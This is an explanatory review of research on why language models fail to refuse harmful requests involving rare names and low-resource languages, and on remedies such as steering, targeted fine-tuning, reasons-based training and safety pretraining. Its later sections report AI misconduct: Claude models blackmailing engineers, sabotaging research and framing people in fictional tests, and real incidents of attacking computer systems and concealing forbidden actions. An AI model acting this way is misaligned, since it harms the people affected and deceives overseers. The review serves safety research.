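Wang and colleagues suggest that models may memorize which substances are dangerous instead of understanding why. They excluded answers in which the model failed to identify the compound or mistook it for another, so confusion about the compound's identity is not an obvious explanation. But a model can identify a compound without knowing its effects on people. They also didn't count how often the names appear in any corpus, so they can't say how much rarity contributed.

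Policy may also explain part of the drop. Some of the newer compounds are not controlled drugs. Fable 5 refused every request for one class of these, while GPT-5.5 refused none. Legal status also affected how often models refused requests for established drugs. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 87% of requests for drugs in the strictest legal category and 21% in the mildest of the four tested. GPT-5.5 refused more than 90% in all four.

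GPT-5.5 refused more often when it reasoned more, by about 14 percentage points on the established set and 17 on the newer one, so reasoning did little to close the gap between the two sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about seven points less often on both sets when it reasoned more.

### One harm signal or several

If models had a single internal signal for harm, training them to refuse when it is active should work for every kind of harm that triggers it. The Stanford factor analysis couldn't test this because it only compared models with one another. Park and colleagues looked inside three models (Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) and found a shared signal and some separate ones.

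For each of 11 kinds of harm, they wrote 100 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. One pair asks for help with a fake invoice scheme and with an honest invoice process. The average difference in the model's activations between the two sides gives a direction *v*<sub>*c*</sub> for that kind of harm. Pairs from all 11 kinds together give a general direction, which they scaled to length one (*g*). They then removed the general part:

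specific part = *v*<sub>*c*</sub> − (*v*<sub>*c*</sub> · *g*) *g*

In two dimensions, if *v*<sub>*c*</sub> were (3, 2) and *g* were (1, 0), the specific part would be (0, 2).

Adding this part made harmless instructions register as harmful mainly for hate and adult content, and hardly at all for fraud, malware, political campaigning and personal financial advice. The 11 kinds of harm ranked in nearly the same order in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. The models may have learned this pattern from similar pretraining text, but the experiment did not test this.

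Refusals varied more from model to model, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. A model can also have a strong signal for one kind of harm that is only weakly connected to refusal. In Qwen, the part specific to hate increased judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made it refuse only 1% of harmless prompts. The part specific to illegal activity increased judgments of harm by just 5.1 points but made it refuse 7.1% of harmless prompts.

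The researchers also added the part of the signal specific to one kind of harm, which has no overlap with the general direction at the layer where they added it. In later layers, the model's activations usually moved towards the general direction, and by more than when the researchers added random directions. Some kinds of harm therefore seem to have their own early signals that feed into a shared one. This makes the shared-mechanism view more plausible for the later stages of processing, but a new kind of harm may first need a route into the shared signal.

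The experiment can't show whether harms that safety training missed have such a route, because Park and colleagues kept a pair of prompts only if the model refused the harmful one and answered the harmless one. A model that fails to refuse may have no signal for that harm, or it may have one that doesn't lead to refusal.

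## Finding out why a rare concept is missed

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, its answer alone seldom shows why. The model may not have understood the request, may have understood it but not detected the harm, or may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Most of the evidence for distinguishing these causes comes from studies that compare languages, because researchers can translate one set of prompts into many languages and compare a model's internal activations across the translations.

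### Three causes and a check for each

Under the imaginary rule against cheese recipes, a model that gives out a recipe for gamalost could have failed in any of these ways:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension failure | The model does not know that gamalost is a cheese | Ask it to explain the request in its own words |
| Recognition failure | It knows this, but nothing in its activations marks the request as forbidden | Compare its internal harm signal for the request and for the harmless twin |
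| Action failure | Its activations mark the request as forbidden, but it answers | Look for requests with a clear harm signal and no refusal |

When Nawal and colleagues asked models to state the goal of each harmful request in English, the four smallest, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests. In Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, they recovered 10.0% to 48.4%, depending on the language. The larger open models and the commercial ones recovered 60.1% to 94.7%, so most of their missed refusals probably have a cause other than failing to understand the request.

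Answers to harmless prompts can also reveal poor comprehension. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test for African languages, counts off-target and incoherent answers separately from refusals. Off-target and incoherent answers became more common in African languages even when the prompt was harmless, so caution about harm can't explain them. They were also much more common in Igbo than in Chichewa, although the benchmark puts both in its lowest resource tier. Comprehension therefore needs checking in each language.

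A model that can restate a request may still not recognize it as harmful. With a closed model, a tester can only ask in a separate conversation whether the request is harmful, and the answer may not reflect how the model processes the request itself. With an open model, the tester can measure the activations as the model processes the request.

Recognizing harm and refusing are at least partly separate inside models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reported a different activation direction for each. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation and trains models to couple the two directions.

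Nawal and colleagues also found evidence of action failure without looking inside the models. They gave four commercial models the same English request and the same translated web page, and required an answer either in English or in the page's language. The models presumably understood the request equally well both times, but 50.3% of the English answers were harmful, compared with 57.4% of those in the page's language. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English. The increase was 12.3 percentage points for Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 for Igbo and Swahili, so it was not larger for rarer languages.

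### The harmfulness direction

At each layer of a model, the activations for a token are a list of several thousand numbers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, the 23-language study from June 2026, used the list for the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful prompts (*μ*<sub>H</sub>) and over harmless ones (*μ*<sub>N</sub>). The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

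*v* = (*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>N</sub>) / ‖*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>N</sub>‖

A prompt's harmfulness score is the projection of its activations *h*(*x*) onto this direction:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Suppose each token had only two activations, which averaged (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (2, 1) then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

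The researchers calculated one direction in the models' activations from ten high-resource languages and used it for all 23 languages. To check that this direction affects refusal, they removed it from the activations. In the high-resource languages, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in one model and to below 15% in the other two.

They used AUC to measure how well the scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

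### Good separation and few refusals

The study tested three models from 2024 on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. Refusals of harmful prompts fell with the resource tier in all three:

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
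| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The tiers hide some large exceptions. Llama refused 57.0% of harmful prompts in Japanese, a high-resource language, and 76.6% in Hebrew, a medium-resource one.

The models had information about harm in the low-resource languages. AUC was above 0.85 in most of these languages and well above the chance level of 0.5 in all of them, including several in which the models rarely refused. However, harmful prompts tended to score lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction to the activations, many refusals returned, but they had to add more of it for the low-resource languages.

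An invented example shows how scores can separate harmful from harmless prompts well while the model misses most of the harmful ones. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 2. If the two groups' averages are *d* apart, AUC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Invented language | Harmful average | Harmless average | AUC | Harmful prompts refused |
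|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3 | 0 | 0.98 | 84% |
| Rare, scores shifted | 1.5 | −1 | 0.96 | 31% |
| Rare, scores overlapping | 1.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 31% |

The two rare languages have the same refusal rate for different reasons. In the shifted language, refusing every prompt that scores above 0.5 would bring refusals of harmful prompts back to 84%, and the model would refuse only 7% of harmless prompts. In the overlapping language, the same change would make the model refuse 69% of harmless prompts, so it would first have to get better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

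### Correcting the shift with a few examples

The researchers tried to correct the shift with a small classifier. It uses ten directions derived from the high-resource languages and a threshold set using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. Otherwise, it removes that direction. The model's parameters don't change.

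Across the six low-resource languages, the new classifier raised refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 10% to 12.7%. Average refusal selectivity rose from about 34 points to 54.5. Two earlier steering methods were tested with the same data. CAST reached 33.6 points, no overall gain over the unmodified models, and AdaSteer reached 6.8 because it made the models refuse 52.8% of harmless prompts.

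The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. Without them, the method raised selectivity from 15.3 to 38.6 points in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, but lowered it from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama. Llama's selectivity reached 41.5 when the examples were included. The size of the shift evidently depends on the model as well as the language.

The remaining missed refusals had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% were on prompts the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were on prompts the classifier had labelled harmful, and the model still did not refuse after the method added the direction. Llama's were split about evenly between the two causes.

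Some of Qwen's apparent action failures may really be failures to write the language. In Amharic, the classifier labelled 84% of harmful prompts harmful, yet more than half of all harmful prompts got no refusal even after the method added the direction. The judge counted garbled answers as non-refusals. A separate study, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), had native speakers read models' answers and found severe corruption of the Amharic script in Qwen2.5's. The 23-language study had no comprehension check to separate such cases from real action failures.

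High AUC may also overstate how well the models detect harm. The harmful prompts came from sets written to test safeguards, such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The two groups differ in subject and style as well as in harm, and those differences remain when the prompts are translated. A direction that only separated prompts about crime from prompts about everyday tasks would also get a high AUC. A stricter test would pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that matches it in subject and style.

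The direction probably also captures more than harm. In the high-resource languages used to define it, the models refused about 88% of harmful prompts, so the difference between the averages must include any sign that a refusal is coming. Low scores in rare languages could then partly reflect the missing refusals instead of explaining them. The study gives good evidence that some usable information survives in these languages, but weaker evidence that the models detect the harm and fail only to refuse.

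All three models are also small and more than two years old. The researchers note that frontier models may work differently.

### The rival account

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, blame the language gap on overlap between harmful and harmless prompts. They tested prompts in 14 languages, and the later study reused many of them. They built what they call the refusal direction in almost the same way, but only from harmful prompts that a model was inclined to refuse.

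Wang and colleagues found that removing the direction they had identified in English stopped most refusals in every other language, too. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and those for different languages were roughly parallel. They conclude that refusal uses one mechanism in all languages where a model is reasonably safe. This is good evidence for a shared mechanism, at least once a request has triggered it. But outside English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters, and the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between them.

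The team measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, *a* is the average distance to other prompts of its own kind and *b* the average distance to prompts of the other kind:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The average over all prompts is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in the other four languages reported. But the results for Yoruba, the least safe language by far, don't fit the overlap account well:

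| Model | Silhouette, German | Silhouette, Yoruba | Harmful requests answered, German | Harmful requests answered, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 1.4% | 56.6% |

In two of the three models, harmful and harmless prompts were more distinct from each other in Yoruba than in German. A downward shift explains this more easily than overlap does, because both clusters can move below the refusal threshold and stay just as far apart.

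The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because harmful and harmless prompts can cluster poorly (a low silhouette score) and still be easy to separate along one direction (a high AUC). Suppose the two kinds of prompt are 3 units apart along one direction, and activations also vary by one unit in each of 99 other directions unrelated to harm. AUC along the useful direction is 0.98. But the average distance between two prompts is about 14.1 if they are the same kind and 14.5 if they are not, so the silhouette score is only 0.02.

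### Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the test by Wang and colleagues. In October 2026, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated it with three more, using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
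| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Here, the languages with the poorest separation were also the least safe, as the overlap account predicts, and Yoruba was no exception.

The directions did not transfer equally well. Removing the English one stopped most refusals in all four languages that Ivanova used for this comparison (she left out Yoruba). Removing the Belarusian one did so in every language except Bashkir, where the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose only from 87.9% to 89.5%. Removing the Tajik one stopped most refusals only in Belarusian, and removing the Bashkir one did so in none of the four. Since the model already answered most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, Ivanova calculated how much of the remaining room for change each removal used up:

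effect = (*c*<sub>after</sub> − *c*<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>before</sub>)

where *c* is the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse. Removing the English direction raised this share in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, an effect of 0.81. Removing Bashkir's own direction lowered it to 72.2%, an effect of −1.30. Whatever separates harmful from harmless prompts in Bashkir at that layer, it isn't what makes the model refuse.

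When Ivanova added the English direction instead, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the model can refuse requests in these languages. This does not show that it detects which requests are harmful, because adding the direction would probably make it refuse harmless requests too.

The choice of layer also affects the diagnosis. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for the main test, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. The two were most alike at about layers 35 to 40, while Tajik's best match was at about layers 20 to 25. A tester who reads only one layer could conclude that a signal is missing when it is at another layer.

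The test used one model and machine translations, which Ivanova checked with her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than as a native speaker. She counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance and did not test whether the model understood the requests, so confused answers may account for part of the very high compliance rates in Bashkir and Tajik.

Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. The smaller Qwen2.5 refused 67% of harmful prompts in Persian in the 23-language study, while the larger version that Ivanova tested refused only 8% in Tajik. The two studies scored answers differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the unfamiliar spelling matters, which would make Tajik similar to a familiar concept under a rare name.

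### Evidence against a shared signal

The results from Oppong and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of the 23-language study. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using translations that native speakers had corrected. For each language, they took the difference *r* between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, without scaling it to length one, and calculated how much of the English difference survived:

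retained share = (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>language</sub>) / (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>English</sub>)

The share was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language, and it was sometimes negative. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at about 27%. If harmful and harmless prompts were 3 units apart in English, as in the invented example, a share of 10% would leave them 0.3 units apart, and AUC would be only about 0.58.

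Both studies tested versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama in Amharic and Swahili, so the choice of languages can't explain the disagreement. But the studies used different prompts. Oppong and colleagues also used a direction from English alone and compared all the models at the same layer, while the 23-language study pooled ten languages and chose the most effective layer for each model. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and warn that models split words in these languages, especially Amharic, into many small tokens, which may distort the measurements.

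They also had native speakers rewrite the prompts with local references. Activations for the literal and rewritten versions differed from those for harmless prompts in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, so local wording seems to matter much less than the language itself. Mistral gave a fluent and harmful answer in Swahili, so in at least one case comprehension was not the problem either.

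Both accounts may be right, but about different languages. In languages that a model handles moderately well, the harm signal seems to be weaker but still present, and a few examples can correct for the shift. In the rarest languages, the signal may be too weak to use. No study has yet tested one model in languages ranging from common to very rare, with matched prompts and a comprehension check, which would be needed to find where one problem gives way to the other.

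### Refusal as an easily overwritten habit

Action failures could also come from the way models learn to refuse. Zhang and colleagues compared training on fixed refusals with training on an unrelated sentence. They argued in November 2026 that a stock refusal is a low-density behaviour, meaning that the model would hardly ever produce such text otherwise and that the text barely depends on the request. For instance, half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful instructions began with the same four words, while the most common opening for ordinary instructions began only about 1% of replies.

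Models can also lose such refusals quickly. Zhang and colleagues taught three models to refuse, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless examples. The fine-tuning raised Mistral's rate of harmful answers from 24% to 87% when it had learned fixed refusals, and from 11% to 70% when it had learned refusals that explained what was wrong with each request. The explanations helped, but most of the safety training was still lost. Models tended to lose more safety when the original model assigned the refusals a lower probability, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each model but only 0.28 across all three.

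"Low density" here describes the model's replies, and the experiments did not test rare languages or names. Still, the argument gives a possible reason why rare inputs might lose protection first. If later training raises the refusal threshold in the invented example from 2 to 2.5, refusals of harmful prompts fall from 84% to 69% in the common language and from 31% to 16% in the rare one. Both drops are 15 points, but the rare language loses about half of its refusals.

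### From languages to rare names and topics

Translating a request changes every word, but using a rare name changes only one, so the harm signal may be just as strong if the rest of the sentence is in plain English and mentions poisoning someone. The findings about languages should apply best to rare names when the name is the only sign of danger, as in the matched prompts described earlier.

The repair may carry over to rare concepts less well than the diagnosis does. A few dozen examples can correct the scores for a whole language because they tend to shift together. Each rare name could shift the score by a different amount, so one threshold might not suit them all, and no developer can collect 64 examples for every obscure substance. A correction did not always transfer even between languages. Gemma's classifier worked about as well in other low-resource languages as in the one that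 supplied the examples (F1 of 0.91 in both cases), but Llama's fell from 0.80 to 0.63.

Comprehension failures may also be more common for names. A model that has trouble recognizing a poison's Yoruba name may still recognize its English one, but an obscure poison may have no better-known name. But in SELECT, missing knowledge seemed to explain only about 35% of failures on narrower concepts. Topics add another difficulty because some kinds of harm have partly separate signals that a single direction could miss.

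The nearest evidence on rare topics comes from an additional test in the 23-language study. The researchers applied their classifier to IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Of these, 1,316 concern local sensitivities, such as religious tensions and regional separatism. The classifier missed only about 3% of the local prompts. Yet even when it labelled a prompt harmful and the method added the harmfulness direction, the models often failed to refuse:

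| Model | All harmful prompts | Local sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 50% |

In Qwen and Llama, action failures were therefore more common on local topics. The low miss rate is less informative because the harmless comparison prompts were general instructions, so a classifier that labelled every mention of separatism harmful would do just as well. The researchers also did not count how often the topics appear in any corpus, so "local" is only a rough proxy for "rare".

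To find out why a model misses a particular name, a tester can add a neutral description of it to the request. If the model gives a recipe for gamalost but declines when the request says "gamalost, a Norwegian cheese", it probably lacked that fact or failed to recall it. If it still gives the recipe, and can explain the request correctly, it either fails to recognize the request as one to refuse or recognizes it and doesn't act on that. In an open model, comparing the harmfulness scores for gamalost and cheddar can help tell these two apart. The tester should also add the description to the matching harmless request, to check whether the word "cheese" is enough to cause a refusal.

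## Extending safe behaviour to rare concepts, and what it costs

The right remedy for a missed refusal depends on its cause. A model that detects harm and answers anyway needs different training from one that never learned that the concept is dangerous. Developers have four main options:

| Remedy | Cause it suits | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Add safety examples for thin areas | The safety data left the area out | Refusals rise only for items in the new examples |
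| Train only parameters shared across languages | The model detects the harm but doesn't refuse | Languages left out of the training stay unsafe |
| Teach reasons | The situation is unlike any training example | Test scores improve but separate audits don't |
| Change the pretraining text | The model never learned that the concept is dangerous | The gain disappears after further fine-tuning |

A rise in false refusals is a warning sign for all four. The studies below cover languages and unusual situations. None of them varied how often a name appeared in pretraining and then measured refusals, so their relevance to rare names is an inference.

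### Adding examples where they are missing

A developer can find areas that safety training barely covers by counting safety examples or by testing the model. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Anthropic found one through testing, when Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios where the model could act on its own. Anthropic's training on harmless behaviour had barely covered such situations because nearly all of it consisted of chat conversations without tools. The team added tool definitions to its existing training prompts and varied the background instructions, without having to write new requests. This substantially reduced misaligned behaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

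Rare names are harder to cover because there are so many. The training examples therefore have to teach safe behaviour that carries over to names they don't mention. To test this, the developer can leave half of a list of obscure substances out of the training data. If refusals rise only for the half that was included, the model has just memorized those names.

The developer also needs to pair each harmful example with a harmless one about the same item, or the model may learn to refuse any prompt that names it. False refusals rose sharply after the fine-tuning in Hausa. The developer should also check whether the pipeline has dropped the hardest prompts, as happened with the political refusals.

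A few examples help most when the model already has the information it needs. In the 23-language study, a few dozen labelled prompts per language made the models noticeably more selective, because the prompts only had to correct a threshold. Similar prompts would help much less if the model didn't know that a substance was poisonous.

AI systems can now do some of this repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training data and methods for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor and tried to improve the model's scores on public safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods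 from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But this approach requires a test that measures the failure, and most rare concepts have no such test, so someone still has to find the gap first.

### Training only the parts that languages share

If a model refuses harmful requests well in English and detects harm in Swahili, it may only need a stronger connection between detecting harm and refusing. Miao, Qiu and colleagues looked for that connection in three open models in *Who Bridges Safety?* (August 2026).

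Miao and colleagues first located the neurons (single units in a layer) that contributed most to refusing harmful prompts, leaving out any that were also important for harmless ones. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if the pair tended to be active together more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, or if setting the first to its average value on harmless prompts noticeably changed the second. They call the linked neurons safety pathways, and each language shared some of its pathways with English.

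To test whether these shared pathways matter, the team set the pathways' neurons to their average activations on harmless prompts. On translated harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 31% to 53%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 33% to 92%. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen pathways changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

For the repair, they translated harmful English prompts and safe replies into other languages. They then trained on both versions but changed only the parameters on the English pathways, which make up 0.5% to 0.7% of each model. The rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail fell in all five languages reported:

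| Language | Gemma 2 9B, before | Gemma 2 9B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5% | 1.3% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 9.5% | 1.6% | 20.3% | 3.2% |
| Korean | 14.6% | 1.6% | 52.4% | 2.0% |
| Bengali | 20.3% | 4.1% | 49.5% | 10.8% |
| Swahili | 14.6% | 2.9% | 37.8% | 5.7% |

It is less clear how much of this gain came from choosing the right parameters. In a comparison across more languages, training random pathways on the same examples cut Llama's unsafe answers from 31.9% to 9.0%, and training the chosen pathways cut them to 5.0%. So about 85% of Llama's improvement came from the examples themselves. In Gemma, training random pathways barely helped (10.9% to 9.6%), while training the chosen ones cut the rate to 2.5%. But LoRA, a common and simpler method that trains a small set of added parameters, also reached 2.5% in Gemma. The pathway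 method had a large advantage over LoRA only in Qwen3 (8.3% against 24.9%).

In the most useful test for rare inputs, the researchers removed one language at a time from Gemma's training data and then tested the model in that language. Across five languages, unsafe answers fell from an average of 10.1% to 3.9%. Korean improved more (10.2% to 1.9%) than Bengali (13.0% to 7.3%). Training on English examples alone reduced Gemma's rate across ten languages from 12.3% to 3.9%, compared with 2.3% when translations were included. In Qwen3, English examples alone left the rate at 23.4%, and adding translations lowered it to 8.3%. A shared mechanism seems to carry refusals into new languages in some models, but developers can't rely on this happening in every model.

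Miao and colleagues explain this with an approximation. Training changes parameters along a gradient, the direction that improves the model's answers fastest. Let *g*<sub>E</sub> be the gradient from the English examples and *g*<sub>L</sub> the gradient from examples in another language, both restricted to the shared pathway. After a small step of size *η*, the error in the other language changes by about

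−*η* [ *g*<sub>L</sub> · *g*<sub>E</sub> + *α* (*g*<sub>L</sub> · *g*<sub>L</sub>) ]

where *α* is the weight given to the other language's own examples. The first term is the transfer from English. If *g*<sub>E</sub> is (2, 1) and *g*<sub>L</sub> is (1, −1), it equals 1, so English training helps a little. If *g*<sub>L</sub> is (−1, 1), it equals −1, and English training makes the other language worse. Adding that language's own examples with *α* = 1 contributes 2 in either case, enough to turn the second result into an improvement. Two languages can therefore use the same parameters and still get no benefit from each other's examples. The same calculation could apply to common and rare names, though nobody has tried it.

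The method raised Qwen3's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 1.6% to 5.6%, but lowered Gemma's from 0.8% to 0.4% and Llama's from 6.4% to 4.0%. These rates aren't broken down by language, so refusals could have risen more in the languages the method was meant to help. Llama's scores in multilingual mathematics and general knowledge changed by less than half a point.

### Teaching reasons instead of cases

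Another way to extend safe behaviour to inputs that no training example covers is to teach the model why some requests are harmful. In 2024, OpenAI tried a version of this called deliberative alignment, which trained its reasoning models to recall the relevant safety rules and reason about them before answering. OpenAI reported that models trained on safety data only in English also resisted harmful requests in other languages, which is good evidence that written rules can carry over between languages. But a rule against helping poisoners may not help if the model hasn't learned that an obscure substance is a poison.

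Anthropic's experiments are a more direct comparison of reasons and cases. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios, then trained copies of it on different data:

| Training data | Size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
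| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasons given | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the second row, training on about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in very similar situations left most of the problem unsolved. Adding reasons to the answers helped much more. The advice data did as well as the largest set with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma in each conversation.

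To make the advice data, Claude took a section of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and invented a user with a difficult problem related to it. Claude then improved the user's question, wrote an answer, and rewrote the answer with that section in view. Skipping the improvement to the question made little difference, but skipping the final rewrite raised misaligned behaviour to 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers. The method therefore mainly requires careful writing, and a developer who copies the format with mediocre answers should expect little benefit.

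Training a model on texts about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well also worked, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. None of these documents were written with the blackmail test in mind.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training covers a situation poorly, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI it was playing had a name other than Claude. If they are right, pretraining text also shapes how a model treats rare concepts missing from its safety examples. The model might still answer cautiously about a substance that appears mostly in safety warnings, but give instructions for using one that appears mostly in laboratory instructions.

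These tests are about the model's own conduct, so they apply best to unusual situations and kinds of harm. The reasons behind safe behaviour might help a model refuse a plan to take control of an elderly relative's affairs, because it can infer the harm from familiar facts. They should help less when the only sign of danger is an unfamiliar name.

A later statement from Anthropic is less optimistic. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team had helped investigate incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

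The two accounts are compatible. In the May experiments, which used older models, the best methods generalised well but the most obvious one did not. Lindsey describes what usually happens, including in newer models trained after those lessons were learned. His statement is a broad judgement in a document about research priorities, so it is weaker evidence about any particular method than a controlled experiment. But it comes from people with access to the models' internal activations and to real failures, and it is a good reason to doubt that teaching principles has solved the problem.

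### Moving safety into pretraining

The remedies described so far start from a pretrained model. Developers can also change the pretraining text so that dangerous subjects appear with an explanation of the danger. In principle, this suits rare concepts well, because pretraining covers far more of them than safety training does.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested the idea on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Another model rewrote moderately unsafe passages as lessons, conversations or podcasts that explain what is wrong, and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which someone declines a request. After ordinary safety training, every version gave almost no unsafe answers. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems:

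| Pretraining text | Unsafe answers after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | 8.4% |

In the last version, the team scattered a special tag through unsafe passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure drops continuations likely to lead to the tag.

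Maini and colleagues found that removing all the unsafe text from the pretraining data made the model less safe than leaving it in. They think a model that has never been trained on harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. Filtering makes dangerous concepts rarer, so this is some of the closest evidence that rarity in pretraining can weaken refusals. But the filter removed whole categories of text at once, and the test did not compare individual concepts.

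The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest effect, but its results, from 300 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, show none.

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the rewritten material was introduced. Three models trained on only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, then on the rewritten material as well. A fourth never trained on the rewritten material. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models before further fine-tuning, and starting at about 20% gave the safest models after it. With the search procedure that avoids the warning tag, starting at the beginning was best.

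The timing also affected the models' factual accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the model trained on the rewritten text from the beginning got 12.7% right, and the model never trained on it got 6.0%. Rewriting unsafe text seems to preserve facts that filtering removes. Models that started on the rewritten text earlier were also trained on more of it, so the experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity. But more rewritten text did not always make a model safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

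Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, added regular safety labels to the pretraining text instead of rewriting it. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small guard model labelled every passage as safe or unsafe and named the type of harm, and they inserted the label directly after the passage. While answering, the trained model writes the same labels and stops if it labels its own words unsafe.

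Li and colleagues measured the effect of doing this in pretraining by comparing the model with one that learned to write the labels only in post-training. Learning them in pretraining raised recall on unsafe answers from 80.4% to 91.2% but lowered precision from 97.8% to 94.9%. For every 1,000 unsafe answers in the test, the model caught about 109 more and raised about 31 more false alarms. The team attributes the gain to the much wider range of subjects in pretraining text. This is the coverage argument applied to an earlier stage of training. If it holds, the gains should be largest on rare subjects, but the paper reports only overall figures, so it doesn't test this.

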